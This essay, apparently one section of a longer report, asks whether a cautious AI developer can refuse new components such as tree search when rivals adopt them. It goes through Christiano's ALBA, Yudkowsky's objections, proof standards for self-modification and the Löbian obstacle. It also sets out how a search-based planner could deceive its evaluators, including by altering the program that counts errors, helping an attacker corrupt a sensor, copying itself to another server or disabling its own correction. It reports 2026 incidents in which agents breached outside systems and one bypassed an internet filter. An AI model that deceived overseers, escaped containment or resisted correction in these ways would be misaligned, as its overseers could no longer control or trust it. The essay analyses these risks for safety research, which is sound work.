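*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, gives a much faster rate, but for a different quantity, which is how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025, including training after the initial phase, and follows those that reached each level with the least computing power. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights gave about 60. For the following year, MIRI's researcher expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One reader in the paper's LessWrong discussion found figures of 16 to 26 plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark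 score, but thought they overstated progress in algorithms.

If catch-up progress cuts the computing power needed to match a given model by a factor of 16 a year, a rival with a tenth of a company's computing power could train a model as good as the company's present one after ten months. A careful developer that counts on its lead in computing power may therefore have less time than it expects before rivals catch up.

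Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives three that correspond to a factor of three or four a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research institute Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data. A company that refuses a new architecture can usually still use better data, so a fast overall rate may be a poor guide to how much progress it gives up by refusing.

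Even a precise average would not show how much one component contributes. A sixfold gain in a year might come from seven components that each add about 30%, since 1.3⁷ is about 6.3. Refusing one of them would then mean losing about a seventh of the year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the whole gain came from one component, refusing it would mean losing all of that progress.

Past progress seems to have been very uneven. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 1.5. Switching to Transformers from LSTMs, an earlier kind of network that processes text one step at a time, accounts for 72% of the gains they could reconstruct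 up to 2023, again on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had put the Transformer's contribution at only about 20%, or nearly two years' worth of progress. Researchers still disagree this much about the field's most famous component years after its adoption, so a company deciding whether to refuse a component that is only months old will know far less about its value.

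Testing the component on a small model may not give a good estimate, because a component's value can depend on scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimated that the gain from LSTMs to early Transformers would be a factor of 352 at the computing power that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was well below that of the largest training runs. This is a very long extrapolation, since their own models had at most 29 million parameters. But if the gain does grow with scale, a small trial may understate how much a large developer would lose by refusing the component.

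The gains from different components may also overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested predicts a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. If the ten components in the illustration overlapped to the same degree, the rival would become 5.8 times as efficient instead of 13.8 times, and the careful developer would keep a 14.7% share instead of 6.8%.

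The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a layout in which only part of the network works on each token. The algorithmic advantage of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers. For a company considering a refusal, the sensible baseline is the best system it could build from the components its scheme does cover. Some of those components may do part of the refused component's job, but the company would have to build such a system at a realistic scale to find out.

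### Races between AI systems

Self-modifying AI systems could face the same choice themselves, with other AIs as rivals. *Self-improvement races*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, notes that the modifications that will probably work include all those guaranteed to work, and many more. An AI willing to take risks therefore has more improvements to choose from and can improve faster.

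Part of the reason is Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as pursuing a certain goal. For many complex systems, running them may be the only way to find out what they will do. A cautious AI can still restrict itself to modifications that it can prove safe, but a rival that tests changes and keeps those that seem to work has more to choose from.

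An AI can have an incentive to adopt a rival's component even if the component might change its goals. If we treat the shares from the illustration as chances of winning outright, an AI that refuses the component has a 43.5% chance of winning, and one that adopts it has a 50% chance. If adopting it also carries a 10% chance of giving the AI goals that it now considers worthless, the AI has a 45% chance of getting what it currently wants, which is still higher than if it refuses.

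That looks like a small improvement, and adopting the component also lowers the rival's chance of winning from 56.5% to 50%. The AI does better to refuse if it values the rival's victory at more than about 23% of its own, and to adopt otherwise. If two AIs both value the other's victory at less than that, both will adopt the component and risk their goals, and neither will gain an advantage over the other.

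CLR expects this problem to be worse between AIs than between groups of people. Human factions mostly have similar values, so each may prefer the other's victory to a takeover by an uncontrolled AI. An AI with human values that faces an AI with very strange ones has less to lose from a risky modification. However, AIs may be better than people at communicating and negotiating compromises.

### Whether developers can agree to wait

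If every developer refused the same component, none would fall behind. Taylor thought that powerful actors can coordinate, and that altruists should be better at it than others. Christiano replied that he had never assumed coordination was impossible. He thought the difficulty was with weak actors who stand to gain from open competition, and who will stay out of any coalition unless it offers them extremely generous terms.

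The earlier arithmetic shows how generous an offer would have to be to keep developers in an agreement to refuse new components. Suppose five of a hundred equal developers ignore the agreement. They start with 5% of all influence. After ten components that each add 30%, they have 42%, and after twelve they have more than half. To keep them in the agreement, the other ninety-five would have to offer them about eight times their starting share.

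The alternative is force, which Christiano considered reasonably likely. He once imagined an agency with sole control of chip factories and data centres. Secretly building a second chip industry would take so many people that the agency could detect it without watching everyone. He offered this as a possibility, not a goal, and critics called it a nightmare. They also pointed out that controls on nuclear technology had not stopped North Korea. A software component would be even harder to control because anyone with a copy of a search program can run it, so the agency would have to control the computers. Christiano regarded alignment as a first line of defence and a complement to regulation, and agreed that good coordination can make up for technical weakness.

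AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, mostly by choice, but in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The change was part of a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy concerns capability levels rather than individual components, but the reasoning is the same as for adopting a component because rivals do. If the leading laboratories are only a few months apart, Anthropic may rarely have enough of a lead to pause.

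Yet companies did pause work that summer. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" capability level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). This pause, too, was prompted by concern about a model's capability level.

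Other pauses followed security breaches during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

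OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

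No company in these cases said it was refusing a new component. Anthropic's pause of its riskier training environments comes closest, but it limited the use of a technique the company already had. The pauses do show that developers will sometimes give up weeks of progress without any promise from their rivals. By the rough conversion above, though, a two-week pause sets a developer back only about half as much as permanently refusing one component worth 30%. Rivals also kept advancing. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's broadest pause.

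Proposals for joint action remained general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Coordination on pace would do more than evaluators to protect a developer that refuses a component, but no company can bring it about alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

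On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These provisions concern how companies govern themselves and do not address which techniques they may use. METR found in November, after the accord, that Anthropic had sped up.

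An agreement to refuse a component would have to be much more specific. The signatories would need to define the component precisely enough to say whether an assistant that drafts thirty plans and picks one is already using the forbidden search. They would also need to see enough of one another's systems to notice if the number of plans grows from thirty to a hundred thousand. Embedded evaluators could help with that, if companies let them examine how a system works as well as what it can do.

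## Building a safe version of a new component

If rivals will not agree to leave the search program alone, the company can try to build a version that its safety scheme covers. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano said his long-term goal was to have an aligned counterpart for every powerful AI technique. At the time, he was working on only two, model-free reinforcement learning and planning in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. He expected powerful AI in the short term to take one of these forms, and thought both were particularly hard to align.

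### What learning leaves out

Taylor's objection that ALBA can compete only with adversaries who use learning depends on what counts as learning. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* describes learning as modelling the world through nested feedback loops. Recognising objects in photographs fits this description, because someone can tell the system whether each answer was right. Philosophy does not fit the description, because people who comment on a philosophical argument need a method for judging the argument that they did not get entirely from other people's comments.

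Taylor's examples of powerful systems that do not fit this description were a design copied from the human brain, a population that evolved in a single large world, and a program written from an explicit understanding of reasoning. ALBA must analyse a rival system before it can produce an equivalent, and she thought it could not analyse any of these.

Christiano replied that learning dominates powerful AI and is harder to make safe. That justifies working on learning first, but it doesn't extend ALBA to anything new. Wei Dai asked why learning should be harder to make safe, and Christiano answered his other questions but not that one. Christiano also said that learning is the hard part of analysing the alternatives. This point matters most to the company, because if every attractive new component contains a learner, work on aligning learners will be useful whichever component arrives.

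Dai also asked why a learner has to be aligned at all, when developers might use one they merely understand well as part of a larger safe design. Christiano thought the learner would need to be benign or corrigible either way. He hoped for "safe and safely composable versions of each important AI ingredient", meaning components that stay safe when developers combine them. He contrasted this with what he called a caricature of MIRI's view, that learning leads to doom and researchers should develop something else.

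Christiano then said that search would fit into ALBA straightforwardly once researchers had solved a problem he called security amplification. This was surprising, since in March 2017 he had named planning as a likely sticking point for his programme. Dai could not see how this extension would work, and guessed that Taylor had not seen it either. The exchange ends with Dai asking Christiano, or anyone else who understood the extension, to write it up. Christiano's other writings describe the planner he had in mind and the problem he wanted to solve, which is enough to work out most of the extension.

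### What the planner does

In March 2018 Christiano described a planner as one of his benchmarks, the unsafe systems that a safe system has to match. If the company's assistant worked like this planner, it would choose its next experiment as follows.

1. A network called the policy suggests a few promising actions.
2. A second network, the world model, predicts what the assistant would observe after each action.
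3. The search repeats these steps from the predicted situations, which produces a branching tree of possible plans. It spends most of its effort on the branches that look best so far.
4. A reward network scores the predicted sequences of actions and observations. A further network, the value function, estimates how well an unfinished branch will turn out, so the search need not follow every branch to its end.
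5. The assistant takes the first action on the best branch, observes the result and searches again.

All of these networks keep learning. The policy learns to predict which action the search will choose, and the world model learns from what the assistant actually observes. People score the sequences that the system rates as most promising, and the reward network learns to predict their scores.

The policy makes the search feasible. With twenty possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion plans. If the policy narrows the choice to three actions at each step, 59,049 remain.

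*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learns to play Go. The system uses 1,600 steps of search to choose each move, then trains its policy to pick the same moves without searching. A better policy makes the next search stronger, which gives the policy better moves to learn from. Christiano saw the same pattern in his own scheme, which alternates between amplification and distillation.

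But the rules of Go determine who has won. The company's planner depends on people's opinions of predicted events, and a search can find plans that people misjudge.

### Why the plans go wrong

Christiano's planner looks for sequences of actions and observations that human evaluators will rate highly. At first, the evaluators can follow the reason for each action. As the plans become more complicated, the evaluators can only judge whether the results look good, and they see those results through reports, charts and cameras.

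Controlling what such instruments show is often easier than improving the world. Suppose the company asks the assistant to reduce the number of errors its next model makes. The assistant could improve the model, or it could alter the program that counts the errors. If altering the program produces a better chart and nobody notices, the search will select that plan. Christiano gives examples that are harder to catch, in which the AI might cooperate with an outside attacker who quietly corrupts a sensor, or put a copy of itself on another server to help arrange the deception. Because the search selects for high ratings, it also selects for deceptions that the evaluators miss.

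The company could tell evaluators to reward plans that keep people in control. The evaluators would then have to distinguish being in control from appearing to be, which Christiano considered very hard even among humans. They could instead reward plans with good outcomes, but then they would have to judge the state of the whole world far into the future. Christiano thought neither approach would work for this planner.

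A planner with the right objective could still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Its networks have learned to perform well on the cases seen so far, but many different networks would do equally well while pursuing somewhat different goals. A network might do what people want because that is its goal, or because appearing helpful serves some other goal. Christiano expected a mixture of the two. The difference might show only in a new situation, and then in many copies of the system at once.

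The reward network can also be wrong about inputs it has never seen, and a search makes this much worse. Suppose it gives an absurdly high score to one bad plan in ten thousand. An assistant that writes a single plan at random will produce such a plan once in ten thousand requests, on average. A search through a hundred thousand random plans will find about ten and almost certainly return one of them.

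The company could show those plans to evaluators and retrain the reward network. Christiano expected serious trouble only if the errors were very hard to remove. In that case, each correction might make it harder for the planner to manipulate its own observations, until it could do so only by overpowering the people around it.

### Making the judge harder to fool

An aligned version could keep the tree search but replace the unaided human judge with a team, in which a person scores the plans together with many copies of an earlier assistant that the company already trusts. One copy might check whether a plan touches the program that counts errors, while another looks for steps whose purpose nobody can explain. The company would also have to train the planner's networks to avoid unacceptable behaviour even on rare inputs. Christiano said that researchers still had to find ways to make that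 training reliable, make such teams capable enough without much overhead, and define bad behaviour in a form that training could use.

The team also has to withstand the plans that the search selects. Security amplification is meant to help with this by building a version of a system for which it is much harder to find an input that makes it behave badly. Christiano preferred to measure this difficulty rather than the proportion of bad inputs, because a powerful search can find an input that would almost never come up by chance. If even the search cannot find a bad input, the system is safe in practice.

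Security amplification is different from reducing random errors. If each of three copies independently misjudges one plan in a hundred, a majority vote among them is wrong about only about three plans in ten thousand. But the vote doesn't help against a plan that exploits a weakness all three copies share, because they will all approve it.

Christiano thought search would fit into his scheme because, with security amplification, a fairly weak but aligned agent could serve as the reward function for a far more powerful search. In 2016 he called this one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of extensive search without giving up alignment.

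He proposed meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent divide up both the input and the reasoning about it, so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose an agent approves any plan that contains a certain phrase. If each copy sees only one word of the plan, or an abstract question about it, the whole phrase may never reach any of them. The copies can also vary their own wording at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to get one copy to say the phrase to another.

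A misleading argument is harder to neutralise, since some copy eventually has to judge it. Christiano hoped that the copies could examine a description of the steps that had convinced them and ask whether those steps should have. He acknowledged that an argument might pass this check at every level and still be wrong, though he found it hard to construct a plausible example. The method could remove only weaknesses inherited from the human, not ones that came from the learning process.

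In a winning entry in *Prize for probable problems*, a commenter called eric_langlois argued that limiting what each copy sees does not protect the whole system. Meta-execution can run any computer program, so an attacker might write an input whose pieces all look harmless but together make the copies run a program of the attacker's choosing. Hackers already do something similar when they chain fragments of a program's own code. William Saunders added that splitting up the input could make such an attack harder to detect, because no copy sees enough of it.

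Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Interest then faded. Some years later, a reader searched for the two terms and found only one passing mention from the previous three years.

Christiano's writings partly answer Dai's question. They show where search would go in the scheme, but not how to make the judge secure enough for it. The earlier conclusion that the company's scheme covers tree search with some work therefore holds only when the search is too weak to find the judge's hidden flaws. A stronger search falls outside the scheme, because the repair depends on an unsolved problem.

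### Deduction, evolution and brain-like designs

Christiano said less about logic. Beyond letting an agent think for longer, which ALBA already allows, he found it hard to say what a useful logical technique would look like. Some of the feedback would be easy to get because a proof checker could provide it. If a network chose which step to try next, the company could train that network much as it trains any other. People would still have to decide which conclusions are worth deriving and, outside software, judge premises that are hard to check. Taylor's point about philosophy applies here, because evaluators may have no reliable way to tell a good premise from a bad one.

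Christiano thought his approach also applied to evolution if the overseer's judgments decide which variants survive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says that if people tried, they could probably breed friendly, docile animals that are somewhat smarter than humans. A breeder observes each animal and chooses which reproduce.

Nobody has that role in Taylor's single large world. The company would need a way to recognise dangerous programs and would have to step in repeatedly to stop them from reproducing. Each intervention might also reduce the efficiency that made the large world attractive. Christiano's suggested analysis in terms of selection and deliberation leaves open what the overseer should reward.

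A brain-like design may be closer to the systems that Christiano studied than Taylor's example implies. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* announces a revised series of essays, which argue that brain-like AI would have an explicit reward function whose design would be critical for alignment. Among the problems they emphasise are continual learning and planning with a learned model. If they are right, the hard part is a learner, as Christiano claimed. But the series treats the safety of brain-like AI as a distinct, unsolved problem that recent progress in AI does not remove. An argument that the company's present network is safe would not apply to a brain-like system just because both learn. An earlier chapter, *The technical alignment problem*, leaves open even whether such an AI should defer to its supervisor, share the supervisor's values or share those of humanity.

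### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that combining safe parts would produce a safe whole. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagines good people who each carry out one small step of a computation by hand without knowing what the whole is for. The computation might be working out something terrible, and their goodness would not affect the result. Even if they could depart from the instructions, they would not know when to do so.

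Yudkowsky applied this to teams whose members each work for one day. Suppose the members start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks without running a program that none of them understands. If they are running such a program, the team is only as safe as the program.

Christiano replied that his plan did not assume that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures in a system, so he planned to build weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. He agreed that a team of aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned optimisation, which would leave him with the original problem. Their disagreement was largely about whether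 difficult thinking can be broken into steps that limited agents understand. Christiano wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

The company's search program illustrates Yudkowsky's point without any such team, because neither the network nor the search program alone would do much to exploit flaws in the scoring.

Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo Zero was a misleading precedent, because an exact rule about who wins corrects errors in its training. Without such a rule, a network trained only on its own evaluations of Go positions might get stuck on bad ones. Christiano accepted that amplification could do no better than a person thinking for an unlimited time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

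Researchers could test part of this. A commenter on the prize post pointed out that AlphaZero cannot influence the calculation that determines the winner, and suggested changing the set-up so that it can. If training then became unstable, the success of game-playing programs would be weaker evidence about the company's assistant, which can influence the people who judge it.

Yudkowsky also objected that anyone can run a program and see whether it solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to establish that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. A careful team needs the harder check too, but a careless team can train without it. Christiano proposed using a more capable overseer with some insight into the agent's reasoning, and separately searching for situations in which the agent would behave badly. He called both hard problems.

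Yudkowsky expected errors to accumulate too. A trained network mostly does what its trainers intended, but he thought it would contain irregularities that a powerful optimiser could find and exploit. Christiano answered that developers would train on the strange inputs as the system produced them, so ordinary errors would keep getting corrected. He worried instead about a rare failure that prevented any later correction, for instance if the network disabled the process for correcting it. He hoped that networks could learn to stay well away from irreversible actions, which might be easier than learning exactly what people want.

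### What a safe version costs

Yudkowsky thought that difficulties of this kind would very plausibly add two years to the development of a safe AI. He also doubted that a complicated stack of systems training other systems would work after only six months of extra effort. He compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. Researchers took much longer than six months to make those networks stable.

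Christiano's figures from 2017 concern computing power instead. He would have been happy with 10% extra for making the training robust, plus an overseer that uses 1,000 times as much computing power per run as the agent but runs only once for every 10,000 runs of the agent. The overseer adds another 10%, for an overhead of 20%. If the company also has to train a series of agents, each needing a fifth as much computing power as the next, the earlier ones add 25% to what the last one needs. Together, these would increase the computing power needed by half.

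These figures were targets that no one had measured, but they show how little overhead a safe version can add before the company would do better without the component. Suppose the new component makes a system 30% more efficient, and the company incurs the overhead only if it adopts the component. With a 20% overhead, the company is still about 8% better off than if it had refused the component. With a 50% overhead, it is about 13% worse off.

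Development time matters more if the developer has to start again for each component. In the earlier illustration, a developer that adopted every component two years late kept at least 37.2% of all influence, assuming it could work on several components at once. If it has a single team that needs two years for each component, and rivals add one every year, it will be five components behind after a decade and have 21.2% of all influence. Christiano's focus on learning makes the most sense as a way to avoid this, since work on one learner may shorten the work on the next.

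A safe version can also show rivals how to build a faster unsafe one. Dai observed that if the company divides tasks into very small pieces for security, a rival can use the same method with larger pieces and probably get better results. A developer who tries to match a certain kind of AI should therefore expect to compete with variants of its own design. Another reader of the prize post worried that amplification would look safe to people who did not understand its remaining problems, and that they might deploy it where they would have held back an obviously dangerous system.

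### Objections that apply beyond ALBA

Some of these criticisms would not matter to a company that never used ALBA. It would not need to know what people can achieve in one day, or whether meta-execution can run arbitrary programs. Yudkowsky also asked how closely an AI must imitate a person for the person's good qualities to carry over. That question applies only to schemes that rely on imitation, and Christiano said his own scheme did not need the imitation to be perfect.

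The objection about combining parts applies to every new component, as does the difficulty of checking that a system does what its developers want and nothing else. A component always joins a system that has others, and Christiano himself argued that other approaches to alignment would face most of the problems Yudkowsky had raised. Every new component would also take extra time to develop safely, though the amount will vary. Adding a proof checker for software might take weeks, while a safe form of open-ended evolution might take longer than anyone can estimate.

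Any scheme that relies on human judgment also has to assume that people, with enough help, can understand what the component has worked out. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. In it, Christiano tries to define what it would take for a question-answering system to be better informed than any simpler computation. If the planner's search has in effect discovered that a plan succeeds by corrupting a sensor, the overseer must be able to find that out too. A new component whose reasoning no overseer can follow would defeat ALBA and the company's scheme, along with most others.

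### Methods that depend less on the architecture

More recent work tries to reduce this dependence on particular components. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model while it trains. According to ARC, developers could then detect signs that the model is deceiving them or exploiting its reward, and train against those signs. They would also estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, instead of waiting to see one in tests. An optional tool would determine whether an output looks good for the right reasons, which the company needs to know about a plan that produces an excellent chart.

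This plan could in principle work for many architectures, since it concerns whatever algorithms the model has learned. It still requires a mathematical definition of good behaviour and depends on several tools that may not work as hoped. A search program or theorem prover outside the network would need its own description, as would its interaction with the network.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes three ways to make AI systems more transparent. Researchers can learn to interpret the networks, replace current machine learning with a more transparent kind of AI, or build transparent agents out of networks that remain opaque. The last option suits a company that wants to add components. It could keep the network that writes plans separate from the program that searches through them, and require the two to communicate in text that reviewers can read. This would not make either part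 safe, and the company would lose some performance if the parts worked better when they exchanged hidden states.

A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes relying on many largely independent safeguards, including examining a model's internals, trying to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring the model soon after release. The aim is to notice a misaligned model early and correct course, so no single safeguard has to be perfect.

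Using several safeguards would help with unfamiliar components if the safeguards rest on different assumptions. Suppose a company has five independent safeguards, each of which would catch a given problem half the time. Together they catch it about 97% of the time. If a new architecture disables three of them, the other two catch it 75% of the time, so the company misses eight times as many problems. Before installing a component, the company should work out which safeguards it would disable and replace them if possible.

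## Letting the AI judge its own modifications

Working out which safeguards a new component would disable takes skill and time, so the company may want to give the job to the assistant. The assistant can read a proposed change faster than any engineer, and it may know the system's code better than anyone on the staff. But it would be judging a change to itself, and the modified system might be more capable than the assistant that approved it. The company has to decide what the assistant must establish before approving a modification.

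### Proof before every change

Mathematical proof is the strictest standard an AI can apply to its own modifications. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with one part that acts in the outside world, which can be an ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms (starting assumptions) that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the ways its surroundings might respond, and the rewards and penalties for what happens.

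The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring more expected reward, over the machine's remaining life, than keeping the current code. The machine switches as soon as it finds such a proof. If it keeps its current code, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms, the machine's resources and the way it searches.

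The machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long to find. Schmidhuber did not think this should worry anyone, since people cannot do much about such improvements either. But people routinely adopt improvements without proof. The company's rival tried its search program without any proof that it would help. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, also tests changes instead of proving them.

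A proof also protects only what the axioms define as reward. If the axioms equate reward with the evaluators' scores, the machine could correctly prove that a successor better at misleading evaluators is an improvement.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own logic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds a successor with the same important properties, which builds another like itself, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, for agents that reason by logic from the same axioms, trusting a later agent means being able to prove that whatever it concludes will be true.

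An agent has to judge its successor without checking each of the successor's decisions in advance. If it could predict them all, it would have little use for the successor. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) studies how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. A reference article, also called *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning.

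A logical agent that tries to turn this kind of belief into a proof runs into Löb's theorem. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement. The theorem is as follows:

If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem limits a reasoner's ability to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. For any particular statement, it can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only if it can prove the statement itself.

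1. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P".
2. Construct a sentence S that T treats as equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Any system with enough arithmetic contains such self-referring sentences.
3. If S is provable, T can also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. T can combine this fact with S to prove P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
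4. Together with the first step, this gives "if S is provable, then P".
5. That is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
6. T can therefore prove that S is provable, and by step 4 it proves P.

Suppose that the assistant acts only on plans it can prove safe in T. One of its plans is to build a faster successor that also uses T and follows the same rule.

1. By reading the successor's code, the assistant can prove that the successor will act only on plans that it has proved safe in T.
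2. Before approving the successor, the assistant must prove that those plans really will be safe.
3. To get there, it needs the principle "if T proves that a plan is safe, then the plan is safe" for every plan the successor might consider.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a given plan only if T proves that the plan is safe.
5. If T proved the principle for all plans, it would therefore prove that every plan is safe, including disastrous ones.

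So the assistant can approve the successor this way only if T is useless as a test of safety. The successor need not be flawed, since an exact copy of the assistant would fail in the same way. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes this problem from the easier one of accepting another agent's judgment about a single action. To delegate, an agent has to affirm every judgment the other might make, which it cannot do even for its own present reasoning.

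The difficulty also arises outside AI design. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to three common assumptions about knowledge or belief: a reasoner believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic proves. Several standard logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves.

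### What the repairs achieve

The simplest repair is to give the first agent a stronger logic than its successor. If the assistant reasons in T plus the assumption that T is reliable, it can approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor cannot approve another one that reasons in T, so the next must use a weaker system. An assistant that starts with ten such assumptions, each stating that the system below it is reliable, can begin a line of ten successors, but each of them can prove less than the one before.

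According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the decline. They constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can prove it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. The same paper suggests that a self-modifying machine might have to leave certain parts of its own code unchanged. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* presents two new logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a reasonable account of human-like knowledge and belief.

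Another repair is to give up certainty and have the agent reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, but he did not prove that they would preserve their properties. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

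These repairs remove one reason an ideal agent might be unable to trust a successor like itself. The company also has to find out whether the successor AI, a trained network, is like that ideal agent.

### Proofs about learned components

To apply a proof standard to a neural network, the company would first have to write down the theorem. "The successor serves its users" has no accepted mathematical definition. Even a precise claim about the network's outputs would be hard to prove, because nobody designed the weights to make proofs easy. A network that recognises 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token inputs, so a proof that covered them all would have to use some regularity in the weights. Training does not guarantee that a usable one exists.

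The proof would also need assumptions about the world the network operates in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent must assume some probabilities for how its environment behaves and how far it can rely on its memory. Since these assumptions are arbitrary, proofs about the environment, unlike those in pure mathematics, are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

The company can still require proof for software changes that have an exact specification, such as a faster sorting routine that must produce the same list as the old one, but it can't require proof for another month of reinforcement learning.

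### Judging a successor like any other outcome

Christiano thought a good reasoner would not need proof. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. When it considers building a successor, it estimates how good the world would be with that successor. If the successor would share the agent's aims, the agent will see that the successor's existence tends to be good. The agent will also take into account any risk in the design, as it would for a new bridge or medical treatment.

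This agent never has to assume that everything it believes is true. Christiano compares an agent's own judgments to the opinions of wise peers, which are strong evidence but can be wrong. He points out that people also trust themselves because of their record, without an axiom of self-trust. He therefore expected researchers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and thought that if they didn't, they could safely hand it to such an AI.

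An error of five percentage points in the agent's estimate can reverse its decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the present assistant is worth 100 to the company, a good successor would be worth 130, and a successor with bad aims would be worth −300. If the assistant gives the successor a 95% chance of being good, the expected value is 108.5, and it should go ahead. If the true chance is 90%, the expected value is 87, and it should refuse.

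Christiano assumed that the agent is well calibrated, meaning that when it gives events a 90% chance, about 90% of them happen. An assistant can become calibrated about experiments because it sees how they turn out, but it has no comparable record of successors with hidden aims. Also, if the assistant estimates the value of a hundred successors and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will probably have overestimated that one's value unless it corrects for the selection.

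His other assumption, that the agent shares our values, is most of what a safety scheme is supposed to achieve. An assistant with slightly different aims could reason just as carefully and would build a successor that kept those aims. Even the right values might not be enough. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), designers who ignore self-modification are likely to give their agent one of two faulty ways of valuing the future. One is to judge the future by whatever standard the agent's successor will hold, which gives the agent a reason to build a successor that is easy to satisfy. The paper defines other ways of valuing the future and proves that an agent using them optimally would make essentially no changes to itself.

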